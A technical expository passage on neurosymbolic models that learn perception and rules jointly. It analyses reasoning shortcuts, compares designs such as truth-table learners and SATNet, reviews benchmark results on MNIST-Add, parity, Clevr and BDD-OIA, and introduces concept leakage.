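With an unrestricted extractor, however, a learned table adds new kinds of failure. In two-bit XOR, the 160 joint shortcuts use 76 different concept maps, which reduce to ten kinds if maps that differ only by flipping or exchanging bits count as the same. Only three of these kinds can occur with the correct XOR table. The other seven, such as replacing one bit with the XOR of both, fit the labels only if the table changes too. Whether learning the rules adds new kinds of failure therefore depends on what the extractor can mix, and the raw totals of 160 and 110,592 don't show this.

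The intended solution's share of the totals also doesn't predict how often a model will learn the right digits, because training doesn't pick a table at random. With four digit values, the intended solution makes up 48 of the 110,640 fitting pairs, or 0.04%. Ignoring unused cells raises its share to 48 of 168, or 29%, and ignoring names as well makes it one pattern out of four. Someone who considered all rule tables equally likely in advance would have a reason to use the 0.04% figure, since an extractor that merges more digits leaves more tables that fit.

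### When unused cells matter

We can safely ignore a cell in the rule table only if the model will never use it. This is guaranteed when training includes every digit pair and the new image is in a familiar style. The guarantee can fail in several ways.

A gap in the training data can increase the number of joint shortcuts. Suppose again that the digits are 0 to 3 and that training omits the pairs with an even digit first and an odd digit second. The same mergers remain possible, but the labels now determine fewer cells, and the number of joint shortcuts rises from 110,592 to 246,480. Of these, 720 have perfect concepts, meaning that their extractors distinguish all four digits. Training never uses the cells for the four missing pairs, and there are 15 ways to fill these cells with at least one error. If we counted only the cells that training uses, all 720 would look like copies of the intended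 solution, although each gives a wrong label for at least one pair of digits.

If the extractor outputs only parities, all the omitted pairs map to the same cell of the rule table, as in the subtraction example, so a single wrong entry makes the model wrong on a quarter of all pairs.

Even without missing pairs, an unfamiliar image can make the label depend on a cell that no training example constrained. For example, a network that has learned to output only 0 and 1 might output a 3 when it sees a badly smudged digit. Correcting a concept by hand, by replacing a learned value with one the network never used in training, also produces an arbitrary label, even if the new value is right. Anyone who reads the table to find out which rules the model has learned will see all of its entries, with no indication of which ones are in use.

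Bortolotti and colleagues measured what happens when such cells are used. They trained a model with a learned inference layer on pairs of digits from 0 to 9, with no concept labels and no (even, odd) pairs. Over five runs, its F1 score for the labels averaged 0.99 on the kinds of pairs it had seen and 0.01 on the missing ones. The model was almost always wrong on the missing pairs, but it should have got about half of them right if training filled the relevant cells by chance. Training must therefore favour some ways of filling the table over others, although the theorem counts them equally.

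## Systems that learn perception and rules together

The wrong solutions a model can reach depend on the design of its inference layer. A small layer may be unable to express some rule tables, while a large one may have more cells than any dataset can fill. Designs also differ in how much of the error in a wrong label they attribute to the extractor and how much to the rules.

### Weights on concepts

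The simplest inference layer is linear. It has a weight for every pairing of a concept value with a label, and a label's score is the sum of its weights for the predicted values. If the extractor is unsure about a value, each possible value's weight is multiplied by its probability. The softmax function then turns the scores into label probabilities. Training adjusts the extractor and the weights together to make the correct label more probable. The weights are easy for people to interpret, since a large weight between "blue wings" and a species means that blue wings count in favour of that species.

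A linear layer can't express XOR. Suppose the first bit adds a₀ or a₁ to the score of the label 1, depending on its value, and the second bit adds b₀ or b₁. XOR requires a₀ + b₁ and a₁ + b₀ to be positive, and a₀ + b₀ and a₁ + b₁ to be negative. But the first two sums have the same total as the last two, so they can't all have the required signs. Of the 16 rule tables for two bits, a linear layer can express all except XOR and its negation.

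This restriction can rule out the intended solutions while leaving shortcuts available. With two-bit XOR and an unrestricted extractor, 168 deterministic pairs of concept map and rule table fit the labels when every table is allowed. Removing the two tables that a linear layer can't express removes 32 of these pairs, including all eight intended ones. The other 136 are all joint reasoning shortcuts that still label every input correctly, for example by computing the XOR inside the extractor and presenting it as a concept. If a shared extractor sees one bit at a time, no pair with a linear layer fits the labels, and poor training accuracy would reveal the problem.

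For their digit tasks, Bortolotti and colleagues used a second-degree polynomial layer, which has a weight for every pair of digits and every label. For MNIST-Add that makes 100 × 19 = 1,900 weights, enough to express any table over two digits. They say a linear layer isn't expressive enough for either digit task. That is true of parity, by the XOR argument. For addition, though, a linear layer could in principle give each possible sum s the score 2s(g₁ + g₂) − s², which is highest when s is the true sum, so the obstacle is more likely to be training. With three or more concepts, the second-degree layer can't express every table. The parity of three bits, for example, needs a term that involves all three.

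### Weights that change with the input

Self-explaining neural networks, a design from 2018, use a weighted sum whose weights depend on the image. In the version that Bortolotti and colleagues tested, one network predicts the concepts, a second scores them, and a third is trained to reconstruct the image. The model multiplies each concept's probability by its score and adds the results to make its prediction. This works like a linear layer for any single image, but the weights may be entirely different for the next one.

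This freedom means that the design allows any labelling, even if the concepts are useless. Suppose the second network recognises by itself that two digits have an odd sum, and gives every concept value the same high score for the label "odd". The probabilities of a digit's ten possible values add up to 1, so the weighted sum is the same whichever digit the extractor predicts. The model then has no rule table in the usual sense, because its label depends on the image as well as on the concept values.

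The original design has a robustness penalty, which discourages the scores from changing abruptly between similar inputs, and a sparsity penalty. Bortolotti and colleagues left out both because the robustness penalty required too much computation and they thought sparsity conflicted with the concept quality they wanted to study. They kept the reconstruction penalty, which encourages the concepts to retain information about the image but doesn't control how the scores depend on it.

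### Learning a truth table

Daniele, Campari and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Symbolic Learning*, store the rules in an explicit truth table. For the sum of two digits, the table has 100 cells, and each cell has 19 adjustable weights, one for each possible sum. The sum with the largest weight is the cell's current content. Training on one example works as follows:

1. For each image, the extractor assigns a confidence to every symbol, and the model picks the symbol with the highest one. Occasionally it picks a symbol at random instead, in order to explore.
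2. The model looks up the cell for the two symbols and outputs its content.
3. It takes the lowest of the three confidences involved, two for the symbols and one for the cell, as its confidence in the answer.
4. If the answer is correct, training raises this confidence. If not, training lowers it.

Suppose the model picks the symbol 3 with confidence 0.9 and the symbol 5 with confidence 0.6, and finds an 8 in the cell for that pair with confidence 0.8. If the correct sum is 9, the training signal goes only to the choice of 5, which has the lowest confidence. Daniele and colleagues value this because it attributes each mistake to a single choice. The least confident choice isn't necessarily the wrong one, so the method relies on many examples to correct wrong attributions.

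On MNIST-Add, the system learned the addition table and labelled 98.8% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 97.2% for DeepProbLog, which was given the table. In a harder version, each image had its own network and the designers provided 20 symbols instead of ten. The system learned to ignore the unnecessary symbols and reached 97.9%. Daniele and colleagues then kept the trained extractor, replaced the table with a new one, and taught the system subtraction from one example of each digit pair, with 98.1% accuracy.

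Besides measuring label accuracy, they matched the anonymous symbols to digits, renamed the table's rows and columns accordingly, and inspected the rules. But sums are a favourable test, because the labels in MNIST-Add rule out joint shortcuts for a shared extractor.

In Daniele and colleagues' parity task, the system sees a sequence of images of 0s and 1s and updates a running value with a 2 × 2 table. They trained it on sequences of four images, tested it on sequences of 20 with 98.7% accuracy, and report that it learned XOR perfectly. The labels didn't guarantee this. The opposite table, which outputs 1 when the image and the running value are equal, adds an extra flip at every step. After four steps the flips cancel out, so this table also gives the right final answer. They cancel out after 20 steps too, so the test on longer sequences couldn't have distinguished the two tables, whereas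 a test on sequences of five images could have.

Bortolotti and colleagues also built a variant that uses probabilities instead of picking one symbol. It makes the same calculation as DeepProbLog, but with a learned table:

probability of label y = sum over all c of (probability of concepts c) × (probability of y in cell c).

A single example can now adjust many cells and symbols at once. Neither version rules out any table of the chosen size, so both allow every shortcut that the extractor permits.

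Another variant trains several extractors for the same table. The first extractor learns together with the table, which is then frozen while the others learn to use it. If the extractors disagree about a concept, the table probably doesn't fully determine its meaning. But this method can't reveal mistakes in the table, because every extractor has to work with it.

### The size of a truth table

Every additional binary concept doubles the size of a truth table. BDD-OIA, a collection of dashcam images labelled with driving actions such as "stop" and "turn left", has 21 binary concepts, so its truth table would need 2²¹ = 2,097,152 cells. For one yes-or-no label, a linear layer would need 22 weights and a second-degree layer 232. Bortolotti and colleagues didn't run either truth-table system on BDD-OIA because storing at least four arrays of 2²¹ numbers exceeded their computing resources.

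One such array takes only about 8 megabytes at four bytes per number. The probabilistic variant, however, needs the probability of every cell for every image. For a batch of 128 images, that is 268 million numbers, or about a gigabyte, not counting what the training algorithm must store to compute its adjustments.

Even with a much larger computer, there would be too little data to train the whole table. BDD-OIA has almost 16,000 training images. If the extractor gives firm answers, each image uses one cell, so more than 99% of the cells would never receive a training example.

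Clevr has even more possible combinations of concepts. Each object has 96 possible descriptions, and Bortolotti and colleagues used scenes with two to four objects, which gives 96² + 96³ + 96⁴, or about 86 million combinations. They therefore split the inference layer in two. The model first predicts the individual concepts, then combines them into descriptions such as "large cube" and "small yellow sphere", from which it predicts the class. Both descriptions appear in the true rules for the classes, so the split seems to give the model part of the answer, but the trained models still learned joint shortcuts.

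Another way to save space is to reuse a small table. To add long numbers, Daniele and colleagues used two tables of 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cells each, one for the next digit of the sum and one for the carry. A single table covering every pair of 15-digit numbers would have 10³⁰ cells. After training on one-digit and then two-digit numbers, the system had learned perfect rules, but it got only 64.1% of 15-digit sums entirely right because the extractor misread about 1.5% of the digits and each sum requires 30 correct readings. This approach works only if the designer already knows that the calculation can proceed one position at a time, with something carried over to the next position.

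### Learning constraints with SATNet

*SATNet* (Wang, Donti and colleagues, 2019) avoids the table by representing rules as constraints. It builds on MAXSAT, the problem of setting variables to true or false so that as many conditions as possible are satisfied. In Sudoku, each of the 81 cells can contain any of nine digits, so there are 729 variables, such as "the top left cell is a 5". The conditions are called clauses, and a typical one is "the top left cell is not a 5, or the cell next to it is not a 5".

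An ordinary MAXSAT solver receives the clauses from a person. SATNet has to learn them, by adjusting a weight for every variable in every clause. True-or-false choices can't change gradually, as this kind of training requires, so SATNet replaces each variable i with an arrow vᵢ of length 1. An arrow that points in a fixed "truth" direction means true, the opposite direction means false, and the angles in between stand for probabilities. Given some filled cells, the solver holds their arrows still and turns the others to make the following quantity as small as possible:

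sum over all pairs of variables i and j of (sᵢ · sⱼ)(vᵢ · vⱼ),

where sᵢ lists the weights of variable i in all the clauses. If two variables have similar weights, this pushes their arrows apart, which suits two neighbouring cells that can't both be a 5. The solver turns one arrow at a time until they settle. Wang and colleagues worked out how the settled solution changes when the weights or the inputs change slightly, so training can adjust both the clauses and a neural network that supplies the inputs.

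The designer limits which rules the model can learn by choosing the number of clauses. For Sudoku, Wang and colleagues allowed 600 clauses and 300 auxiliary variables, which can store intermediate results. This gives about 618,000 weights, whereas a truth table covering every way to fill the 81 cells or leave them blank would have 10⁸¹ entries. Using few clauses helps prevent overfitting but excludes rules that need more. The limit does not determine which image a symbol should stand for. The learned weights are real numbers rather than "true" or "false" conditions, which makes them harder to read than a truth table.

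SATNet learned from 9,000 Sudoku puzzles with the digits given as symbols and solved 98.3% of 1,000 new ones, while the best convolutional network in the comparison solved 15.1%. In visual Sudoku, each given digit is an MNIST image, and an image of a 0 marks an empty cell. A convolutional network classified the images and passed its predictions to SATNet, and together they solved 63.2% of new puzzles. Wang and colleagues estimated that the best possible score was about 75%, because a puzzle has 36.2 given digits on average and their kind of network misclassifies 0.8% of digits. The result appeared to show a system learning digits and the rules of Sudoku together, and the paper received an honourable mention for best paper at a leading machine-learning conference.

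### How digit labels reached the perception network

*Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (Chang, Flokas and colleagues, 2020) found that the published code trained SATNet's perception network with digit labels. Training compared the completed board with the correct one in all 81 cells, including those given at the start. This is harmless with symbolic inputs, because SATNet copies the given digits and they always match. With images, SATNet copies the perception network's guesses, so comparing them with the correct digits amounts to ordinary supervised training of a digit classifier.

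Chang and colleagues ran the code again with ten random starting points, and then excluded the given cells from the comparison:

| Experiment | Symbolic puzzles solved | Visual puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Original report | 98.3% | 63.2% |
| Original code, average of ten runs | 97.6% | 11.9% |
| Given cells excluded, average of ten runs | 97.6% | 0% |

Without the leaked labels, the perception network never classified digits better than chance. Even with them, eight of the ten runs failed completely. In the two successful runs, Sudoku accuracy stayed at zero for the first few passes through the data while the network learned to read digits, then rose.

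Marconato and colleagues list this paper among the early observations of reasoning shortcuts. Under the definition used here, though, SATNet's failure wasn't a shortcut. A shortcut gives correct labels on the training data, whereas SATNet without the leak failed to learn even its training puzzles, solving 0% of them. Still, the case shows that a joint learner's high score on the final answers isn't enough to establish that it learned its concepts from those answers.

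Chang and colleagues proposed a much simpler test, in which a network reads one digit and SATNet must learn which of ten outputs corresponds to each of the network's ten symbols. When both parts had a learning rate of 0.001, nine of ten runs failed and the average accuracy was 19.9%. Lowering the network's learning rate a hundredfold raised the average accuracy to 96.3%, and changes to the training algorithm and the network's output layer raised it to 99.1%. The new output layer allowed the ten output units to switch on independently, so the network could represent a digit by a combination of units. The final accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the network learned one symbol per digit.

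### Repairing SATNet

In *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021) trained a system to solve visual Sudoku without labels for the given digits. They first used a generative network called InfoGAN to sort the images into nine clusters by appearance, and trained a classifier to recognise the clusters. They then trained SATNet while working out which cluster corresponded to which digit in the solutions. Once the matching was clear, they held it constant and trained the whole system further. The system solved 64.8% of new puzzles and read 98.9% of the given digits correctly.

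They also traced SATNet's frequent failures with leaked labels to an error in its code and to the way the network received the comparison with the given digits. After they corrected both, SATNet reliably solved about 66.5% of puzzles with the leaked labels, close to the original report, but it still solved none without the leak.

The repaired system tells digits apart mainly by how the images look, since two 7s usually look more alike than a 7 and a 4. This works only if images that look alike show the same digit often enough. The method needed about 88% of the images to be in the right cluster, and four of ten InfoGAN runs fell short of that. It also had to be given the correct number of clusters in advance.

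*Learning to Solve Constraint Satisfaction Problems with Recurrent Transformer* (2023) later reported 93.5% on SATNet's visual puzzles without labels for the given digits. It also found that the system by Topan and colleagues solved none of a harder set of puzzles. The newer model is a transformer, so its rules are in ordinary network weights, which people can't read as they would a table or a list of clauses.

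### Searching for a program

A system can search for a program that computes the label instead of adjusting a table. The designer supplies building blocks, such as addition, comparison and remainders, and the system tries combinations of them on the learned symbols. This idea comes from inductive logic programming, whose methods learn logical rules from examples and traditionally require symbolic inputs.

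Program search can be extended to images by using each candidate program to infer possible concept labels. If the candidate is "add the digits" and the label is 8, only nine pairs of digits are possible. The system can choose the pair that the extractor finds most likely, use it to train the extractor, and compare how well different programs explain the data. MetaAbd, a 2021 system by Dai and Muggleton, takes a similar approach, learning symbols and a logical theory together using a probabilistic score. Daniele and colleagues point out that MetaAbd starts with complex logical building blocks, whereas their truth table assumes very little. They also note that the Apperception Engine uses pretrained networks for image input, so it doesn't learn to perceive and reason at the same time. Bortolotti and colleagues count a program-based system by Tang and Ellis (2023) among the joint learners, along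 with Pix2Code (2024), which composes visual concepts into programs.

Program search excludes every table that the building blocks can't express within the length the system explores. Very few of the 2¹⁰⁰ ways to fill a parity table for two digits correspond to a short program, but some wrong solutions do. The shortcut in the biased parity data, subtracting one learned parity from the other, needs one operation, while the intended program for digits needs two, an addition and a remainder. Leaving subtraction out of the language would rule out this error, but "the two parities differ" is just as short and gives the correct label for all 100 pairs of digits.

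## What happens when both parts are trained on labels alone

Bortolotti and colleagues trained several of these designs without annotating the concepts in any image. On parity and on rendered scenes, the models predicted the labels almost perfectly, but none of them learned the intended concepts. The results show less clearly how wrong the rules were, because merged concepts also distort the score for the rules.

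### Tasks and models

MNIST-Add and MNIST-SumParity each had 42,000 training examples and 6,000 test examples, covering all 100 digit pairs. The Clevr task had 6,000 training images, each showing two to four objects and belonging to one of three classes:

- a large cube and a large cylinder
- a small metal cube and a small sphere
- a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere

The fourth task was BDD-OIA, the dashcam collection, where the model decides separately whether the car can move forward, should stop, can turn left and can turn right.

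DeepProbLog received the correct rules and served as a comparison. The other five models had to learn the rules: a concept bottleneck model with a linear or second-degree layer, a self-explaining network, Deep Symbolic Learning's truth table, the probabilistic version of that table, and the variant in which several extractors use one table. All of them used a shared extractor for digits and for Clevr objects. Bortolotti and colleagues ran each model from five random starting points and averaged the scores.

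Besides the labels, the bottleneck model's training included an entropy term that mildly rewarded using all concept values about equally often, and the self-explaining network had to reconstruct its input. Neither addition indicates which concept is which.

### Scoring concepts that have no names

The scoring has three steps:

1. Pair the learned values with the true ones by their correlation on the test images, using the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for optimal matching.
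2. Rename the learned values accordingly and compare them with the true ones. This gives the concept score.
3. Translate the true concepts into the model's own names, feed them into the learned rules and compare the resulting labels with the correct ones. This gives the rule score.

One of the bottleneck models trained on MNIST-Add shows why the renaming is necessary. Its output 0 meant the digit 4 and its output 1 meant the digit 3, so its table had an 8 in the cell for outputs 0 and 0 and a 6 in the cell for outputs 1 and 1. These entries look wrong if the outputs are read as digits. To test the rules on a 3 and an 8, the procedure looks up the corresponding outputs, 1 and 9, and that cell contains 11. After renaming, the whole table is the ordinary addition table.

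All three scores are F1 scores averaged over classes, so a digit that the model never predicts contributes a zero. A fourth measure, the collapse score, is

collapse = 1 − p/m,

where p is the number of different concept values that the model predicts on the test set and m is the number of possible values. A model that uses only two of the ten digit values has a collapse score of 0.8.

### Addition

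With a shared extractor, MNIST-Add has no joint shortcuts, so it tests whether these models can learn both parts when the labels are informative enough. These are the average scores:

| Model | Labels | Concepts | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog (rules supplied) | 0.98 | 0.99 | – |
| Bottleneck model | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Truth table | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Probabilistic truth table | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
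| Several extractors, one table | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Self-explaining network | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

The bottleneck model and the truth table, trained only on sums, learned both to read digits and to add them. Bortolotti and colleagues say that all models except the one with several extractors scored at least 0.90 on concepts, but the self-explaining network also scored below that. Its input-dependent weights let it predict sums correctly without good concepts.

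### Parity

On MNIST-SumParity, the same designs predicted the labels about as well but lost the digits:

| Model | Labels | Concepts | Rules | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog (rules supplied) | 0.99 | 0.43 | – | 0.36 |
| Bottleneck model | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Truth table | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Probabilistic truth table | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Several extractors, one table | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
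| Self-explaining network | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.01 |

The two truth-table models scored as expected for an extractor that outputs only parity. Such an extractor has one output for all even digits and another for all odd ones, and the matching can pair each output with only one digit, say 0 and 1. The output matched to 0 is given for every 0 but is correct only one time in five, so the F1 score for that digit is 1/3. The digit 1 also scores 1/3 and the other eight score zero, so the average over ten digits is 0.07. Since the collapse score also barely varied between runs, all ten runs of these two models probably ended with a parity extractor.

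The bottleneck model's label score is 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.18. Four runs at 0.99 and one at 0.54 would produce exactly these numbers. If that is what happened, the run at 0.54 did little better than guessing and failed to learn the task. It would not be a joint shortcut, because a model with a joint shortcut still predicts the labels correctly.

### What a rule score near one half means

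With two possible labels, guessing would also give a rule score of about 0.5. The models still predicted the labels correctly, so their rules must have worked on the concepts that the extractor supplied.

The matching pairs one of a parity extractor's two outputs with an even digit and the other with an odd digit, so the four cells that the extractor uses agree with the correct parity rule. However, the rule score covers all 100 cells for the ten digits, and the extractor never uses the other 96. If half of those are right by chance, 52 of the 100 cells are right, close to what the truth-table models scored.

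The score is still useful for predicting what happens when people correct the concepts, but it is poor evidence about the rule that the model applies to images. (The model with several extractors scored only 0.36, so luck in unused cells can't be the whole explanation there.)

In the biased version of the task, the bottleneck model's label score was only 0.01 on the (even, odd) pairs missing from training, but its rule score was 0.47. A parity extractor sends all images of these pairs to one wrong cell, while the true digits are spread over 25 cells, about half of which are right by chance.

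Early mistakes by the extractor may explain why the one cell that matters was almost always wrong, though Bortolotti and colleagues didn't test this. Suppose the extractor, early in training, gives each digit a 10% chance of having the wrong parity. An (even, even) pair then puts 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of its probability on the (even, odd) cell, and so does an (odd, odd) pair. Both are labelled 0. An (odd, even) pair, labelled 1, puts only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% there. Training therefore pushes the cell strongly towards 0, although the correct label for the missing pairs is 1.

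### Scenes and driving images

For Clevr, Bortolotti and colleagues report only three models, which they chose partly because they fit the training data well:

| Model | Labels | Concepts | Rules | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog (rules supplied) | 0.99 | 0.25 | – | 0.57 |
| Bottleneck model | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Probabilistic truth table | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.57 |

The class rules explain much of the failure to learn concepts. They mention only two of the eight colours, blue and yellow, so whether an object is red or green never affects the label. Even a model with the correct rules can predict the labels without telling the other six colours apart.

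The rule scores of 0.01 are harder to interpret. If the three classes were equally common, a model that always gave the same answer would score 0.17, and random guessing would score about 0.33. Arbitrary entries in an unused part of the rules should produce a poor score, but not one this far below guessing. The test covered only 100 randomly chosen combinations of concepts, and Bortolotti and colleagues don't explain why the scores are so low. The concept scores are better evidence that the models learned joint shortcuts here.

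BDD-OIA is the only task with real photographs, and neither model solved it:

| Model | Labels | Concepts | Rules | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog (rules supplied) | 0.69 | 0.44 | – | 0.88 |
| Bottleneck model | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.06 |

Bortolotti and colleagues write that these results show the same trend as the others, but here the models often got both the labels and the concepts wrong, while in the other tasks they got only the concepts wrong. With label scores this low, nobody can tell how many of the concept errors come from shortcuts and how many from the difficulty of reading traffic scenes.

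The collapse scores for BDD-OIA are also hard to interpret. The paper defines m both as the number of combinations that occur among the true or predicted concepts of the test set and as the number of all possible combinations. For ten digits, both definitions give 10. For 21 binary concepts, the second gives over two million, and since the test set has only about 4,500 images, every model would score above 0.99. The reported 0.06 must therefore use something like the first definition. Under that definition, a model can score low by predicting many different wrong combinations. The authors suspect that the bottleneck model's score is low because its training ended far from the optimum.

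### Is simplicity bias the cause?

Bortolotti and colleagues take the widespread collapse as a strong hint of simplicity bias. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) describes this bias in terms of data compression. A learner tries to keep the total description short, counting both the description of its model and the description of whatever the model fails to predict. With more data, a complex model can give the shorter total, because a simple model's errors add up.

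On this account, more data wouldn't lead the model to learn digits in MNIST-SumParity. A parity extractor with a small table already makes no errors on the labels, so the digit reader's extra complexity doesn't improve accuracy. In MNIST-Add, the parity extractor would mislabel many sums, so training favours the digit reader. The parity extractor is probably simpler more because it needs fewer concepts and table cells than because its perception task is easier, since neither the even digits nor the odd digits share a shape and it still has to recognise all ten.

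Whether training really prefers simple solutions depends on how much collapse one would expect without such a preference. The paper gives no baseline, but the earlier counts for ten digits provide some:

| How the solution is chosen | Average number of values used | Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rule supplied, all fitting concept maps equally likely | 6.7 | 0.33 |
| Rules learned, all fitting concept maps equally likely | 7.3 | 0.27 |
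| Rules learned, all fitting pairs of map and table equally likely | 3.2 | 0.68 |

DeepProbLog's collapse score of 0.36 is about what a random choice among the fitting maps would give, so it is not evidence of simplicity bias. The bottleneck model's score of 0.66 is far above the second baseline but almost the same as the third, which favours merging because more tables fit when digits are merged. One could call this a form of simplicity bias or a consequence of how many solutions there are.

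The truth-table models are the best evidence of a real preference for fewer values. Only about one in twelve of the concept-and-rule pairs that fit the labels uses just two values, the smallest number that can work, yet these models seem to have learned such a pair in all ten runs.

The self-explaining network is the exception, with a collapse score of 0.01. It uses all ten values but still confuses digits, as its concept score of only 0.49 shows. In the main text, Bortolotti and colleagues attribute the lack of collapse to the flexible inference layer rather than to reconstruction, which had no such effect when they added it to the bottleneck model. In the appendix, however, they suggest that both contributed. Because the inference layer can recognise parity by itself, training on labels does little to make the concepts merge or to make them correct.

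Studies with supplied rules also suggest that simplicity alone doesn't determine which solution a model learns. In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025), a model learned XOR from images of 0s and 1s. Reading the digits correctly and swapping them are equally simple solutions. All 20 runs got the labels right, but 11 of them swapped the digits, about as many as expected by chance.

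*Accelerating NeurASP with vectorization and caching* (2026) describes a task with playing cards in which a card's value is its rank multiplied by a number for its suit. The 3 of clubs and the 2 of spades both have the value 6, so the network can merge them without affecting the label. Over five runs, the label accuracy converged to the same level, but the concept accuracy varied widely and the network merged a different number of cards each time, differences that an average over the runs can hide.

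Xu compared the shortcuts in arithmetic experiments with supplied rules against a chance baseline. In ten runs on a task with products, all 94 observed shortcuts occurred where the product was 0. For example, a model that misreads (0, 3) as (0, 7) still gets the product right. Xu then simulated independent reading errors at each trained model's own error rates. The simulated shortcuts also clustered at 0, but there were only 6.2 per run, compared with 9.4 in the real models. The arithmetic therefore explains where the shortcuts occurred, but independent errors account for only about two thirds of them. When models learn their rules, a similar comparison would help separate the effect of training from that of the task.

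### Later benchmarks

Newer work has not yet independently replicated these results with learned rules. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon et al., 2026) reviews 123 papers on concept bottleneck models and finds that the ten most popular datasets all have noisy, missing or subjective concept annotations. Its benchmark shows fictional robots whose type depends on their body parts through a known rule, so researchers can compare a learned rule with the true one. The paper's models receive concept labels during training, but researchers could withhold those labels and use them only for scoring.

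In *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2026) return to models with supplied rules. They make these models output sets of plausible concepts and labels instead of single answers. They caution that some of their guarantees rely on properties that may not hold if the inference layer is learned.

*Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (2026) is closer to the joint problem. It presents a system that learns logical rules from images without labels for the symbols, then uses language models to name the learned concepts. It reports strong performance on Kandinsky patterns, pictures of coloured shapes arranged according to a rule. As with MNIST-SumParity, good predictions on such a task wouldn't establish that the concepts are right.

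### When a count of zero was not enough

The most surprising result is in the appendix. Bortolotti and colleagues also trained the bottleneck model on MNIST-Add without its entropy term:

| Bottleneck model on MNIST-Add | Labels | Concepts | Rules | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With entropy term | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Without entropy term | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.08 |

The task has no deterministic joint shortcuts, and the label predictions look equally good in both rows. Yet without the entropy term, the model learned much worse concepts and mostly wrong rules.

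This is consistent with the theory, which guarantees the intended semantics only for models that reach the maximum likelihood. The average negative log-likelihood on test images was 0.26 without the entropy term and 0.11 with it, which means the typical probability of the correct sum was about 77% without the term and 90% with it. The label score doesn't reflect this difference because it depends only on which sum the model gives the highest probability. Someone who stops training when the labels look good may stop too early for the theorem to apply.

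The scores also show that the inference layer must have used the extractor's exact probabilities, not just the most likely value for each digit. If a shared extractor gave only a single value, and gave the same one for two different digits, such as 3 and 4, the table would assign 3 + 5 and 4 + 5 the same sum. Such conflicts would give at least 18 of the 100 digit pairs the wrong sum, limiting label accuracy to about 82%. The model reached 98%, even though its most likely concept value was wrong for about a fifth of the digits. When two digits have the same most likely value, the extractor may still give that value a probability of 90% for one digit and 60% for the other, and the inference layer can use this difference to distinguish them.

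## Concept leakage and how it differs from a joint shortcut

Concept leakage means that a learned concept contains information about the label, or about other concepts, beyond what the true concept contains. The exact probabilities that can help an inference layer tell two digits apart can also carry this extra information. Like a joint shortcut, leakage can leave the labels accurate while making the concepts untrustworthy. But a joint shortcut can exist without leakage, and leakage occurs in tasks where the definition of a joint shortcut doesn't apply. One remedy for leakage would reward some joint shortcuts.

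### How extra information gets into a score

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy image. One of its concepts is the tumour's grade, meaning how aggressive the tumour looks under a microscope. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't on the list of concepts. To put invented numbers on the example, suppose the image contains some hint of spread and the extractor gives these scores for "high grade":

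| Tumour | No sign of spread | Sign of spread |
|---|---|---|
| Low grade | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| High grade | 0.85 | 0.95 |

Rounding the scores gives the right grade every time. But the unrounded scores also encode whether the cancer has spread, and a flexible inference layer can learn to use that information.

Training on labels encourages this arrangement. Shifting a score by 0.1 barely lowers concept accuracy, and it improves the predicted treatment once the inference layer responds to the shift. Because the two parts train together, the inference layer can learn the code while the extractor is still developing it.

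This becomes a problem when a doctor corrects the model. Suppose a tumour is high-grade but hasn't spread, and the model scores it as low-grade. If the doctor changes the score to 1, the inference layer may recommend the wrong treatment even though the concept is now correct, because it has learned that scores near 0.95 mean the cancer has spread.

How much a model leaks depends partly on how strongly training enforces the concept annotations. Joint training minimises

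λ × (error on the concepts) + (error on the label),

where the designer chooses λ. Setting λ to 0 gives training on labels alone, the setting in which joint shortcuts arise. Parisini and colleagues trained models on two yes-or-no concepts, with the label "at least one of them is true". With λ = 1, the scores for the first concept varied somewhat with the second concept and the label. With λ = 0.01, they were distributed more like the label than like the concept.

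### The first reports

Researchers noticed leakage soon after Koh and colleagues revived concept bottlenecks in 2020. In 2021, Margeloiu and colleagues examined which pixels influenced each predicted concept. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) summarises their result as showing that an extractor can predict a concept accurately without relying only on features specific to that concept.

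Margeloiu and colleagues also compared three training schedules. In joint training, both parts learn at once. In sequential training, the extractor learns from concept annotations first, and the inference layer then learns from the extractor's predictions. In independent training, the inference layer learns from the true concept values and receives the extractor's scores only once the model is in use. They found that independent training came closest to the intended behaviour, while models trained the other two ways tended to encode extra information, according to *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026).

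Also in 2021, Mahinpei and colleagues showed that soft scores (probabilities or other continuous values) let the inference layer use information about the label or other concepts. They found that sequential training leaks about as much as joint training, even though its extractor is trained without the labels. Any neural network's scores contain information about the image beyond the concept, and an inference layer trained on those scores can use it. They also found leakage, though weaker, in hard concepts, which can only be 0 or 1. In 2022, Havasi and colleagues linked leakage to lists of concepts that don't fully determine the label.

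### Two ways to measure leakage

Later work measures leakage in bits. The entropy H(y) is the uncertainty about the label, and equals one bit if two labels are equally likely. The mutual information I(c; y) is the number of bits by which knowing c reduces that uncertainty. With g for the true concepts and c for the learned ones, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as

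I(y; c | g) = H(y | g) − H(y | c, g).

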